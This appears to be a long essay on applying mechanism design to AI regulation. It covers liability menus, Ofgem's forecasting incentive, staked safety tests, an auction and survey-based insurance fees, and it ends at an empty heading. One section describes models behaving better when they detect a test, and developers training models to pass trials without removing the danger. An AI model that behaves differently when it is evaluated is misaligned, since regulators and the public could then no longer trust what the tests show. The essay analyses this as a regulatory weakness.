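The theory comes from the regulation of monopolies. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), David Baron and Roger Myerson gave the regulator a menu of prices, each with its own subsidy, designed so that a firm does best by choosing the price meant for its true costs. In 1986, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the idea to a regulator that can see what a firm spends but not how hard it tried to cut costs. Their menu lets the firm choose how much of any overspending it will bear. A firm that knows its costs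 will be low takes a large fixed fee and most of the risk, while a firm with high costs prefers a smaller fee and more reimbursement.

A menu works only if the types value its terms differently. In the running example, each extra $1bn that a developer must forfeit after an accident costs the low type $10m on average and the high type $100m. The low type will therefore accept some trades of more liability for more profit that the high type refuses, while the high type will accept none that the low type refuses. Economists call this *single crossing* because, if you draw a curve for each type through the combinations of profit and liability it finds equally good, the two curves cross only once. Approval alone lacks this property because it is worth $1bn to both types, so a regulator with nothing else to offer cannot tell them apart.

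### Two offers for two types

Suppose the regulator offers the developer two options. Under option A, the developer releases the model immediately, earns $1bn and forfeits *F* if there is an accident. Under option B, it releases the model in stages, perhaps to vetted customers first, and earns $0.7bn. Assume for now that the staged release is worth the same to both types of developer and prevents the accident.

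The high type expects $1bn − 0.1*F* from option A, so it takes B if *F* is at least $3bn. The low type expects $1bn − 0.01*F* and takes A if *F* is at most $30bn. Any *F* between those figures separates them. Liability alone needed an *F* above $10bn, so it could not sort a developer with only $8bn to lose. The menu can:

| | Low type | High type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option A, with $8bn forfeited after an accident | **$0.92bn** | $0.2bn |
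| Option B, staged release | $0.7bn | **$0.7bn** |

Under the menu, a smaller threat of liability is enough to deter the high type from immediate release, because the threat only has to make immediate release worth less than the $0.7bn from a staged release. Without the menu, liability would have to make release a loss.

With the menu, the public gets 0.6 × $0.8bn + 0.4 × $0.7bn = $0.76bn, more than the $0.48bn available to a regulator that knew the type but could only approve or refuse. Most of the improvement comes from having a safe staged release at all. Requiring it of everyone would give the public $0.70bn, so the menu adds only $0.06bn. The menu adds more when a staged release is worth less. If it were worth only $0.3bn for either type, requiring it of everyone would yield $0.30bn and the menu $0.60bn. A regulator that prescribes the trial itself, as Guerreiro and colleagues propose,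 offers no such choice.

The menu also rewards a developer for investigating its own model, which the 5 percent approval rule discouraged. A developer that has $8bn at stake and has not investigated expects $0.63bn from option A at the average risk of 4.6 percent, so it takes B for $0.7bn. If it investigates first, it has a 60 percent chance of finding that it can safely take A, and its expected profit rises to $0.83bn. It would so be willing to pay up to $0.13bn for an investigation.

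### What happens when the assumptions fail

A staged release may be worth less to the high type, because the early stages could expose the danger and end the release. With $8bn at stake, the high type still chooses B if it expects more than $0.2bn from it. Below that it risks A, and the types pool again. A regulator that promises to stop the release at the first bad sign may therefore deter the developers it most wants to choose B.

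Staging may also leave some of the risk in place. If a tenth remains, the expected harm from each high type in option B is $0.2bn, and the public still gains a net $0.5bn from the release. If more than 35 percent remains, the expected harm exceeds the $0.7bn benefit, and the regulator would do better to refuse the high type.

Real estimates also vary continuously. A developer takes B if its estimate exceeds $0.3bn ÷ *F*, which is 3.75 percent when *F* is $8bn, so its choice reveals only whether its estimate is above or below that threshold. The threshold is also too high, because the public does better with a staged release whenever the risk is above 1.5 percent. An *F* of $20bn would lower the threshold to 1.5 percent, but this developer can't pay that much. Limited liability doesn't defeat the menu, although it did defeat accident charges. It does let developers with estimates between 1.5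 and 3.75 percent release immediately when the public would prefer a staged release.

### The information rent and who pays it

A regulator that knew it faced a high type could refuse the release, or allow a staged release and charge up to $0.7bn for it. Either way, the developer could end up with nothing. A regulator that doesn't know the type has to leave a high type at least $0.2bn, because the developer can get that much by taking option A. This $0.2bn is the *information rent*, the amount the regulator must give up to make the truthful choice worthwhile. Option B as described leaves the high type more than this, so the regulator could charge almost $0.5bn for it without changing the high type's choice.

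The rent depends on how much the developer can lose. It is $0.7bn if the developer forfeits $3bn after an accident, and falls to zero if it forfeits $10bn, when posing as a low type is no longer profitable.

If the staged release is safe, the rent comes out of what customers pay for the model, and the state loses only a fee it might have collected. Without a staged release, the state would have to pay each high type $0.2bn of taxpayers' money to keep its model off the market. If the staged release still carries some risk, the people exposed to it bear part of the burden. The regulator could shrink the rent by charging an entry fee for option A, but low types would then have to pay the fee because the regulator can't tell them apart from high types. Baron and Myerson's regulator faces a similar trade-off, and worsens the terms for high-cost firms to leave less money with low-cost ones.

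### Ofgem's menu for energy networks

Ofgem ran a menu of this kind for years. Local energy networks are monopolies, so Ofgem sets a budget for each company, and a company that spends less than its budget keeps part of the difference. Companies therefore gain by exaggerating their expected costs. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework Consultation* (2018) describes the remedy, the *information quality incentive*, which Ofgem first applied to capital spending and later extended to operating costs.

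The company's forecast determined three things: its budget, its share of any underspending or overspending, and an upfront payment or penalty. The budget gave Ofgem's own cost estimate three times the weight of the company's forecast. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, reproduced the terms for local electricity networks in a 2015 ruling. These are the figures for a company whose efficient costs Ofgem puts at £100m:

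| Company's forecast | Budget | Company's share of the difference | Upfront payment | Result if it spends £100m | Result if it spends £110m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £90m | £97.5m | 65% | £3.1m | £1.5m | −£5.1m |
| £100m | £100m | 60% | £1.7m | **£1.7m** | −£4.3m |
| £110m | £102.5m | 55% | £0.1m | £1.5m | **−£4.1m** |
| £120m | £105m | 50% | −£1.8m | £0.7m | −£4.3m |
| £130m | £107.5m | 45% | −£3.9m | −£0.6m | −£5.1m |

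A company that expects to spend £100m but forecasts £120m gets a budget of £105m. It underspends by £5m and keeps half of that, or £2.5m. After the £1.8m penalty, it has £0.7m left, £1m less than if it had forecast £100m. Without the upfront payments, it would have done best to forecast £130m. With them, a company that expects to spend £100m or £110m does best by forecasting that amount.

Companies still exaggerated their spending forecasts. In the price controls then running, according to Ofgem, electricity distributors forecast on average 15 percent more than they were on course to spend (excluding the company whose plan Ofgem had approved early), and gas distributors over 20 percent more. More accurate forecasts would have earned the electricity distributors roughly £100m more, equal to a quarter of their expected income from the incentives.

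Some of the gap between forecast and actual costs may have been due to luck or good management. The companies told Ofgem that its evaluation ignored specific reasons why costs had come in low, and Ofgem accepted that part of the gap could reflect real savings. Prices for labour and materials had also risen less than expected. But the forecasts had been too high over successive price controls, and honest mistakes should have made some of them too low.

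### Why the incentive was too weak

The penalty for a moderate exaggeration was small. In the table, a company that expects to spend £100m loses only about £0.2m by forecasting £110m. The loss grows with the square of the error, as it does under the squared-error scoring rule, so it is small for the exaggerations companies are most often tempted to make. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives an example from gas distribution in which a company that forecast £105m and spent £85m received £12.1m, only £0.3m less than if it had forecast £85m.

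The scheme also required Ofgem to form its own cost estimate without relying on the company's plan, but Ofgem admitted that company forecasts could influence its estimate. In the matrix, each 1 percent added to Ofgem's estimate was worth about £0.6m to the company. An exaggeration of 10 percent would therefore pay for itself if it raised Ofgem's estimate by even half a percent.

The scheme also worked only if companies cared solely about expected profit. Ofgem suspected that managers were risk-averse or preferred beating a target to earning the most money. The scheme was hard to understand, so some managers may not have known that honesty paid.

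Ofgem considered a stronger version that would have raised the cost of the £20m exaggeration from £0.3m to £2m. But a company could then face a severe upfront penalty over a small, honest disagreement with Ofgem. Utility Week reported that Ofgem planned to drop the scheme for the next round of price controls and score business plans on cost and quality instead. Utility Week also reported that Ofgem tied a company's share of savings to the regulator's confidence in the cost estimates. Companies therefore no longer revealed information by choosing their own share, because Ofgem's confidence determined it.

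The new approach has not clearly stopped companies from exaggerating. In December 2025, Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the spending companies requested, compared with 84 percent in the previous round, according to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. That ratio also depends on how strict Ofgem is, so it is weak evidence either way.

An AI menu could avoid some of these problems. The high type in the running example loses $0.5bn by choosing the wrong option, a loss its managers would notice. The regulator can also fix *F* and the stages before it hears from the developer. But it still needs to know roughly what a staged release costs, and it would probably ask the developers, who would have reason to exaggerate.

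### Fryer's proposal for AI

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal article of March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues for applying mechanism design to AI regulation because regulators often can't observe a developer's costs, motives or daily conduct. Fryer says he works with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms more meritocratic than human judgment because the legal exposure wasn't worth it. His examples concern discrimination in hiring rather than catastrophic risk, but they show how a uniform rule can lead companies to drop products the regulator would have wanted.

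Fryer's opening argument diagnoses the problem but contains no options, prices or penalties. The simplest menu in the spirit of his proposal would have two tracks. A developer could give a certified auditor full access in return for lighter regulation, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability for any harm. The menu is meant to lead safe developers to choose the audit and dangerous ones to choose liability.

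This assigns liability to the developers that find it most expensive. Hyperdimensional's *putting private governance into action*, a proposal for private AI regulators, shows the difficulty. Developers could volunteer for certification and a yearly audit in exchange for immunity from all tort liability in the state. If a developer has $8bn to lose, immunity is worth $0.08bn to the low type in the running example and $0.8bn to the high type. The high type would therefore pay any fee that the low type would. If a failed applicant loses only its fee, the certifier has to reject more than nine in ten high types to deter them from applying, so the separation comes entirely from the audit rather than the menu.

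A large fine for deceiving the auditor would deter more high types from the audit track. But a high type with only $8bn to lose would choose liability and release its model, because it would still expect to make $0.2bn. The regulator would have learned that the developer was dangerous without preventing the harm. A useful menu also has to make dangerous developers safer under the option they choose.

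### Developers differ in more than their risk

The regulator wants to infer risk from the choice, but other private facts affect the choice too. A developer racing a rival may lose far more from a staged release than one with a secure market. A risk-averse low type may take option B because it fears losing $8bn. Pre-commitment had the same problem when banks had different costs of capital.

With $8bn at stake, the menu separates the types as long as staging costs each developer between $0.08bn and $0.8bn, a tenfold range. If staging costs less, a low type takes B and looks dangerous, but the public also does better with B in that case. The harmful mistake happens when staging costs a high type more than $0.8bn, because that developer then releases immediately. The regulator can counter this by raising *F* for developers that can afford it, or by making the staged release less costly.

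This tolerance comes from the tenfold difference in risk between the types. If their risks were 4 and 6 percent, the menu would separate them only if staging cost between $0.32bn and $0.48bn. Menus are therefore better at identifying unusually dangerous models than at ranking similar ones. A developer's choice also depends on what it believes, so a developer that sincerely underestimates its risk will choose option A.

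### The regulator may change the terms

A developer that chooses option B has in effect admitted that its model is dangerous. The regulator could use that admission against the developer, for example by imposing harsher conditions on its next model. In the running example, a high type that expected such treatment to cost it more than $0.5bn would choose A instead. Economists use the term *ratchet effect* for this tendency of firms to stop being candid when candour leads to tougher terms later.

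The regulator may also be tempted to relent after an accident. Once the types have separated, the developers in option A are all low types, so a government might not want to bankrupt a leading AI company that had been unlucky. But if high types think their chance of being let off is above about 63 percent, they will choose A too.

Ofgem relented in a milder way. It had promised that, under the information quality incentive, an electricity network would break even if it forecast and then spent exactly what Ofgem estimated. After the companies had submitted their plans, Ofgem raised the break-even point to 2.9 percent above its estimate. According to the CMA, Ofgem calculated that this cost consumers about £290m through smaller penalties. British Gas appealed, arguing that the change could not improve plans already submitted and would lead companies to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied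 that, after its other adjustments, no company would have earned a reward without the change, and that this would have damaged trust in the scheme. The CMA partly upheld the appeal and cut the companies' revenue by about £105m, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*.

The case suggests that people harmed by a change, as well as the companies, should have a right of appeal. A legislature could also fix the terms in a contract for each release and bar the regulator from using a developer's choice against it in other proceedings. But a promise is unlikely to make an official ignore evidence of a 10 percent chance of a $20bn accident. The regulator's promise is most believable if the regulator would still want to keep it after learning what the developer's choice reveals. Option B meets that condition for the current model if the staged release is safe, because the public gains $0.7bn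 from allowing the release and nothing from revoking it. The regulator has no such reason to disregard what it has learned when it considers the developer's next model.

### Paying for danger

A developer that declares a high risk under this menu is allowed to earn $0.7bn. Critics could fairly ask why the state should reward a company for building something dangerous, and whether other companies would then take less care.

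The low type still earns more than the high type, $0.92bn against $0.7bn, so no developer gains by making its model riskier or by pretending that it is. A high type that could fix its model would gain $0.22bn by doing so, much less than the $0.72bn that a developer with $8bn to lose would gain under liability alone. But with a safe staged release available, the public gains only $0.1bn from the fix, so the developer's incentive is still large enough. If staging leaves a tenth of the harm, the public gains $0.3bn from the fix, so the objection holds and the menu rewards safety too little. The regulator could then charge a $0.1bn fee for the staged release, which would raise the developer's gain from the fix to $0.32bn. The high type would still prefer option B.

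Cash payments for staying off the market would be harder to defend because they would attract companies with no model worth releasing, which could claim to have a dangerous one and collect the money. Permission for a staged release would not attract these companies, since they would have no use for it.

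## Requiring developers to stake money on passing a safety test

Under the menu in the last section, a developer that released immediately lost money only after an accident, which might not happen for years. A regulator can instead make the developer bet on the result of a safety test, which both will know within weeks. Singh and colleagues build their theory of AI regulation on such bets. Their regulator looks at whether the provider will risk its own capital on a model, rather than trying to prove that the model is unsafe.

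### Thirty trials and a stake

Suppose a developer earns a licence worth $1bn if its model gets through 30 independent trials without a failure. Assume for now that the low type's model fails 1 percent of trials and the high type's fails 10 percent. The low type passes with probability 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, and the high type with probability 0.90³⁰, or 0.042. A developer pays a stake to take the test, and the regulator keeps it whatever the result.

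On average, the test is worth $740m to the low type and $42m to the high type, so only the low type will put up a stake between those amounts. An accident charge had to exceed $10bn to have the same effect, because the high type has a 96 percent chance of failing the test but only a 10 percent chance of an accident. The developer also pays the stake in advance, so it can't avoid paying by going bankrupt.

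If failure rates can take any value, the size of the stake determines which developers enter. With a $215m stake, a developer enters if it thinks its chance of passing is above 21.5 percent, which means a failure rate below 5 percent. The regulator can calculate this cutoff without knowing how many developers are low types, but it has to know what the licence is worth.

The stake also gives developers a reason to investigate their models. A developer that doesn't know its type expects to gain $246m by entering. If it investigates first and enters only if it finds it is the low type, it expects to gain $315m, so the investigation is worth up to $69m.

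A developer that chooses to stake money shows that it expects to pass the test. Regulators can infer from this how likely the developer thinks an accident is after release, but only because the example assumes that failures in the test match the real-world danger.

### What the stake adds to the test

A regulator could run the same test without a stake. The table shows what the public would get in each case if every developer could take the test once, ignoring the cost of testing. The stake itself is a transfer to the state, so it doesn't change the total.

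| Test | Low type passes | High type passes | Stakes that attract only the low type | Public gets, no stake | Public gets, with stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trial, no failure allowed | 99% | 90% | $900m to $990m | $0.12bn | $0.48bn |
| 10 trials, no failure allowed | 90% | 35% | $349m to $904m | $0.29bn | $0.43bn |
| 30 trials, no failure allowed | 74% | 4.2% | $42m to $740m | $0.34bn | $0.36bn |
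| 100 trials, up to 3 failures allowed | 98% | 0.8% | $8m to $982m | $0.47bn | $0.47bn |

With 30 trials, the stake adds only $0.02bn, because the test already stops almost every high type. The stake adds much more when the test is short. With a single trial, a stake of $950m would get the public nearly all of the $0.48bn available to a regulator that knew the developer's type, but a small mistake about the licence's value would make the scheme fail. Stakes are therefore most useful where good trials are scarce or expensive.

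Stakes also matter when developers can retake the test. If the 30-trial test is free, a developer with a high-risk model has an even chance of passing at least once in 16 attempts. With a $215m stake, it loses an average of $172m per attempt.

### Statistical contracts for drug trials

The idea comes from work on drug approval. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that an ordinary statistical test does nothing to discourage a company from running a trial of a drug it knows is a placebo and hoping for luck. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates, Jordan and colleagues worked out how a regulator could discourage this.

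In the paper's example, a trial costs $10m, and an ineffective drug has a 5 percent chance of approval while an effective one has an 80 percent chance. If approval is worth $100m, a company with an ineffective drug expects to earn only $5m from a trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1bn, it expects to earn $50m and runs the trial. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs will be ineffective. The regulator can deter companies from testing ineffective drugs by cutting those drugs' chance of approval to 0.5 percent.

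The same test can be strict enough for a small market and far too lax for a large one. In a clinical trial, the cost of the trial serves as the stake. Running an AI model through a set of test questions may cost much less, so an AI regulator would probably have to add a fee.

In what Bates and colleagues call a *statistical contract*, a company pays for a trial and receives a licence whose value depends on the results. The contract is incentive-aligned if no company with an ineffective product can expect to profit from it. They prove that a contract meets this condition exactly when the value of the licence divided by the cost of the trial is an *e-value*, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 for any product that falls short of the standard. In the 30-trial test with a $215m stake, the score is 4.66 for a pass and zero for a fail. A model with a 5 percent chance of failing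 each trial has an average score of 1, and a worse model averages less.

### Which rules a stake can enforce

Bates and colleagues protect a given test against bluffing. Singh and colleagues ask which rules any scheme of this kind could enforce. They aim for what they call a *perfect market outcome*, in which every compliant provider enters the market and every non-compliant one stays out. In their setup, a provider's type is the probability distribution of the results its AI model would produce. A rule classifies each distribution as compliant or non-compliant.

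Their main theorem is that a perfect market outcome is possible if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a *credal set*, which is a closed and convex set of distributions. Convex means that a mixture of any two members is also a member. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly on the limit counts as non-compliant.

The rule that a model must fail fewer than 5 percent of trials meets this condition. If a provider answers some requests with a model that fails 6 percent of the time and the rest with one that fails 10 percent of the time, the mixture still fails more than 5 percent of the time.

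Separate limits for separate dangers do not meet this condition. Suppose a model must fail fewer than 5 percent of hacking trials and fewer than 5 percent of biological weapons trials. Model A fails 8 percent of the hacking trials and none of the biological weapons trials, while model B does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that picks one of them at random for each request fails 4 percent of each kind and complies. If the payout depends on a single test result, this provider's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn. The regulator therefore can't make entry profitable for the mixture without making it profitable for at least one of A and B.

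The regulator could ban such mixtures too, but that would exclude a single model that fails 4 percent of each kind. The obstacle seems smaller in practice than in the theorem, because a regulator with hundreds of results could estimate the two failure rates separately and distinguish the mixture from either model. It would still have to decide whether to accept the mixture.

The same reasoning applies to any rule about a model's worst performance across groups. The paper's main text lists such rules as enforceable, but its closing statement on broader impact correctly warns that providers can game them by randomising.

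### Turning test results into a payoff

Under the simplest licence, a provider receives the full value of the licence if it passes the test and nothing if it fails. To keep out non-compliant providers, the regulator needs a test that they pass with a probability no higher than the stake divided by the value of the licence. For example, a $50m stake on a $1bn licence requires a test with a false pass rate of at most 5 percent. Singh and colleagues show that a provider that knows its model's failure rate and cares only about average profit will prefer this all-or-nothing licence.

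A provider that is less sure of its model may not want to lose everything over one failure. It can instead be tested with a method called *testing by betting*. Its stake becomes its starting balance, and it chooses how much of the balance to bet on each trial. Its licence then allows it to earn revenue equal to its final balance, up to a cap.

Suppose again that the limit is a 5 percent failure rate, and the regulator sets odds that are fair for a model exactly at the limit. A provider that bets the maximum on every trial multiplies its balance by 1/0.95 with each pass and loses all of it at the first failure. If it starts with $215m, it has $1bn after 30 passes. The 30-trial licence is equivalent to this strategy, which is the boldest the rules allow. A cautious low type might bet less, so that its balance grows by 4.2 percent with each pass and falls by 80 percent with each failure. Starting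 from the same $215m, it would have $740m after 30 passes, or $142m after 29 passes and one failure.

If a model fails 5 percent of trials or more, no betting strategy can give its provider an expected balance above the stake. The provider could still break even by betting nothing and taking a licence worth what it had paid. Singh and colleagues assume that such a provider would not take part. A cautious regulator would charge slightly more than the opening balance, because otherwise the provider could release a dangerous model on a small scale at no net cost.

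### Experiments on bird pictures and fairness

Singh and colleagues tested their scheme on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training pictures, 95 percent of waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well using only the background. The experiment's rule prohibited models from relying on this shortcut.

One simulated provider used ordinary training, which often produces a model that relies on the shortcut. A second used a method that reduces this reliance. Entry cost 15 units, and the licence could be worth at most 250. After 300 pictures for calibration, the licence of the second provider, which was compliant, grew to the maximum, while the first never recovered its fee. Nearly all the difference came from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land. The regulator's task was easy, however, because it defined non-compliance using a model trained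 in the ordinary way, mixed with random guessing. A real regulator would rarely know so well what it wanted to exclude.

The fairness experiment used simulated data and required a model's rates of positive predictions for two groups to differ by less than 60 percentage points. A provider with a gap of 40 points gained by entering, and one with a gap of 60 did not. The regulator didn't need a list of unfair distributions because providers bet on their own fairness. But it scored them on a measure somewhat stricter than the rule, and the paper acknowledges that this can keep out providers that only just comply.

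Neither experiment concerns catastrophic risk, and no company staked any money. Rare failures would be much harder to test for. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials passes the 30-trial test 97 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 passes 99.7 percent of the time. Only a stake between $970m and $997m would distinguish the two models. The test would therefore need many more trials, or it would need to use more frequent events as a proxy for the rare ones, as bank supervision does.

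### An auction that rewards effort

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) also has developers put money at risk before approval, but the purpose is to encourage them to exceed a minimum compliance standard. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant. The regulator rejects models below the minimum, pairs the rest at random and gives the developer of the more compliant model in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. This is an *all-pay auction*, because the losers don't get back what they spent.

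With only a minimum standard, every developer that enters does the minimum. The bonus gives developers a reason to do more. If a developer's value for the bonus is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $200m, then by the paper's formula a developer that values it at $100m spends $25m above the minimum, and one that values it at $200m spends $100m above it. In calculations with assumed distributions of values, the auction raised participation by about 15 percent and spending on compliance by about 20 percent. The gain in participation disappeared when the minimum was very cheap or very expensive to meet.

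A high bid shows that a developer values the bonus highly, not that it believes its model is safe. The auction addresses hidden action, here the effort a developer puts into safety, and assumes that the regulator can measure the result. Bornstein and colleagues assume that the developer's test data and the regulator's come from the same distribution, and that more spending always increases compliance. They support the second assumption with a face-recognition experiment in which a measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4 as the share of training data from the minority group rose from 5 to 50 percent. A regulator could use the auction alongside a stake, since a stake gives developers no particular reason to exceed the standard.

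### When the test misses the danger

A stake is only as effective as the test it depends on. Suppose a high-risk developer knows that the trials trigger fewer than half the failures that real use would. Its model then fails less than 5 percent of trials, and a $215m stake no longer deters it. The developer might know this from its own testing while the regulator does not, so the scheme would reward it for knowing the test's weaknesses.

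A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In a mild example, Transluce found that models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Such behaviour makes the test result less reliable and also undermines the calculation, because the 30 trials are no longer independent. If a high type's model has a 50 percent chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout, its chance of passing rises from 4 to 52 percent. More trials of the same kind would barely reduce that figure.

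The developer can also train its model on the kind of questions it expects on the test. A high type that lowers its failure rate on the test to 1 percent can expect to make $525m after paying a $215m stake. It makes the same amount whether it has removed the danger or only taught the model to pass, and teaching the model to pass may well be cheaper. Singh and colleagues list this as a problem their theory doesn't solve.

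It would help a little if an AI regulator took the stake first and then drew new, secret trials. Otherwise a developer could run the same questions in private and pay only once it knew that its model would pass. In the drug framework, the company likewise accepts the cost and the reward before it generates any data, a condition that *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) emphasises.

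### Large and small developers

Whether a $215m stake deters a developer depends mainly on the value of the licence rather than the developer's wealth. If the licence is worth $10bn, the high type's 4.2 percent chance of passing is worth $424m, more than the stake, so it enters. If the licence is worth $200m, even the low type stays out. A fixed stake of $215m separates the types for licences worth between $0.29bn and $5.1bn. That range is wide, but licences for the most capable models could be worth more, and a licence for a start-up's model could be worth less. The regulator could set the stake as a share of the licence's value, but developers know that value better than the regulator does and would have reason to understate it.

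The developer's wealth also matters, because the low type has a 26 percent chance of losing its stake. A large company can absorb the loss, but a small one may be unable to raise the money or unwilling to risk bankruptcy. Bates and colleagues note that their contracts still deter bad products when companies are risk-averse, but may also deter some good ones. Singh and colleagues warn that schemes like theirs could strengthen the position of large incumbents.

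Longer tests would ease this problem, since the 100-trial test in the table needs a stake of only $8m to keep out the high type. The regulator could let each developer choose between a short test with a large stake and a long test with a small one. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) develops a menu of this kind, in which each type a company can report has its own pass mark, cost and reward.

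### Sincere overconfidence

A stake can't deter a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe. If the developer puts the failure rate at 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, it expects to make $525m, so it pays the $215m. But its model then fails the test 96 percent of the time, before any member of the public has used it, which is a protection that accident charges didn't provide.

This protection comes from the trials. The stake only makes the developer lose money if the model fails, which might make it more careful next time. The protection also requires the regulator's test to be independent of the developer's beliefs. If the developer is overconfident because it has overlooked a danger, and it helped the regulator design the trials, the trials may not test for that danger. The model would then pass, and the developer's willingness to stake $215m would add to the regulator's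 false confidence that the model is safe.

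## Insurance and indemnity fees based on surveyed risk estimates

A stake depends on a safety test, and no existing test measures the chance of a catastrophe. A regulator could instead charge developers for the risk in advance, as an insurer charges a premium. As with a stake, the developer can't avoid the fee by going bankrupt later. But someone has to estimate the risk, and the developer, which knows most about it, pays more if the estimate is higher.

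Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes taking the number from a survey that pays experts, including the developers, for honest answers.

### A fee for every training run

Under Trout's scheme, the government covers AI disasters too large for private insurers, and developers must take part. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do. Periodically, perhaps yearly, it asks experts how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause each disaster within a given time. Most respondents are independent, but developers answer too. A developer that skipped the last survey may not train a new frontier model until it has taken part in another. The agency uses the answers to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey. Developers pay a fee for each training run above a threshold of "effective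 compute", meaning computing operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

Trout would spend part of the money on safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add more to projects with more contributors.

He expects a survey to cost less than inspections and to be safer, because a developer can report what its secrets imply about risk without revealing them. But the agency can only ask about disasters that somebody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes this as the main obstacle to estimating AI risk. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024, the Treasury's terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses from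 a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

In the running example, release is worth $1bn. A fee equal to the expected harm would be $0.2bn for the low type and $2bn for the high type, so only the low type would go ahead, and the public would get the full $0.48bn. If the survey can't distinguish the types, both pay $0.92bn, the fee for the average risk of 4.6 percent. Both then go ahead, and the public gets $0.08bn, the same as with no information.

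The fee's timing is also a problem, because the developer pays before training, when it can't yet have tested the finished model. If tests later show that the model is dangerous, the developer has already paid the fee and still gains $1bn by releasing. A fee that depends on the test results would have to come due at release.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The agency can't wait for a disaster to find out which experts were right. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that experts also have little reason to care about a reward that arrives after a global catastrophe. Trout therefore uses *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a rule that pays experts based on how their answers compare with those of other experts. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced the rule for questions whose true answer nobody can check.

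Each respondent answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted. Its score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, which is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. Respondents earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

Suppose 30 percent of respondents say the risk is above 5 percent, but respondents predicted on average that only 20 percent would say so. That answer earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 points. The other answer earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 points, although it is more than twice as popular.

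The rule can reward honesty because people who hold a view have reason to think it is more common than other people think it is, since whatever convinced them has probably convinced someone else. Suppose 30 percent of experts conclude that the risk is above 5 percent if the evidence of danger is strong, and 10 percent do if it is weak. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand and nobody can see which one holds, the experts' average prediction of that share is about 20 percent in both.

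| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts who answer "above 5 percent" | 30% | 10% |
| Average prediction | 20% | 20% |
| Score for "above" | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| Score for "below" | −0.13 | 0.12 |

An expert who believes the risk is above 5 percent now puts the chance of strong evidence at 75 percent. She expects 0.13 points for answering "above" and −0.07 for answering "below", so she expects to gain 0.20 points by answering honestly. An expert who believes the risk is below 5 percent expects to gain 0.22 points by answering honestly.

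### What the rule assumes about respondents

Honesty is an equilibrium in this example, meaning that each respondent does best by being honest if the others are. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) sets out the assumptions behind Prelec's result. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about how answers will be distributed, and those beliefs must treat all respondents alike. Each respondent's evidence must be independent of the others' given the true state of the world, and the group must be infinitely large.

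A large enough finite group works, but the size needed depends on the respondents' starting beliefs, which the agency doesn't know. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the rule to train language models, cites an example with three respondents in which the rule fails to reward honesty. It also notes that the incentive shrinks when people already know how opinion is divided. If everyone has read that 30 percent of experts say "above", everyone predicts 30 percent, and both answers score zero. Trout would therefore bar participants from surveying experts just before the government does. But published surveys of AI researchers would still be available, including one that Trout cites.

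Robust Bayesian Truth Serum is a variant for small groups. The agency takes a second respondent's prediction, raises it a little if the first respondent answered "above" or lowers it a little if she answered "below", and pays the first respondent according to how well the adjusted figure predicts a third respondent's answer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) examines what happens when people's beliefs are more detailed than the two possible answers, as risk estimates surely are. In equilibrium, respondents switch from one answer to the other at a threshold that depends on how they expect others to answer. This threshold may not be the 5 percent named in the question, so an answer of "above 5 percent" could mean "above 3 percent".

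The assumption that respondents are alike causes the most serious problem, because the regulator wants to learn what only the developer has seen. Suppose private tests have convinced a developer that its model is dangerous, while the evidence available to everyone else is weak. The developer expects only 10 percent of respondents to answer "above". An honest answer then scores −0.69 and a false one 0.12, so the developer earns more by hiding what it knows, and larger payments strengthen that incentive. Bayesian Truth Serum therefore can't be relied on to reveal what only one respondent knows, though it can collect evidence that many people hold in part.

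The agency could avoid this problem by surveying people who have all seen the same tests, such as the developer's safety staff and any outside evaluators with access. Their answers would then be based on the same evidence. But there may be only a dozen such people, most of them employed by the developer.

Experiments offer limited support for such payment rules. Lehmann reviewed over 25 of them and concluded that nobody should yet rely on them in policy or business, because the evidence is "sparse and weak" and respondents rarely understand how their answers affect their pay. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, described in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), participants were honest more often when they received a fixed payment than when a related rule based their pay on comparing their answers.

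Simpler rules have done better. In one trial that Lehmann describes, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts. Those whose pay depended on how well they predicted a skilled panel's forecasts were more accurate than those without that incentive. But rewarding people for matching others discourages them from reporting what only they know. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to label it "lynx" if nobody else is likely to recognise the species.

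### A developer whose answer raises its own fee

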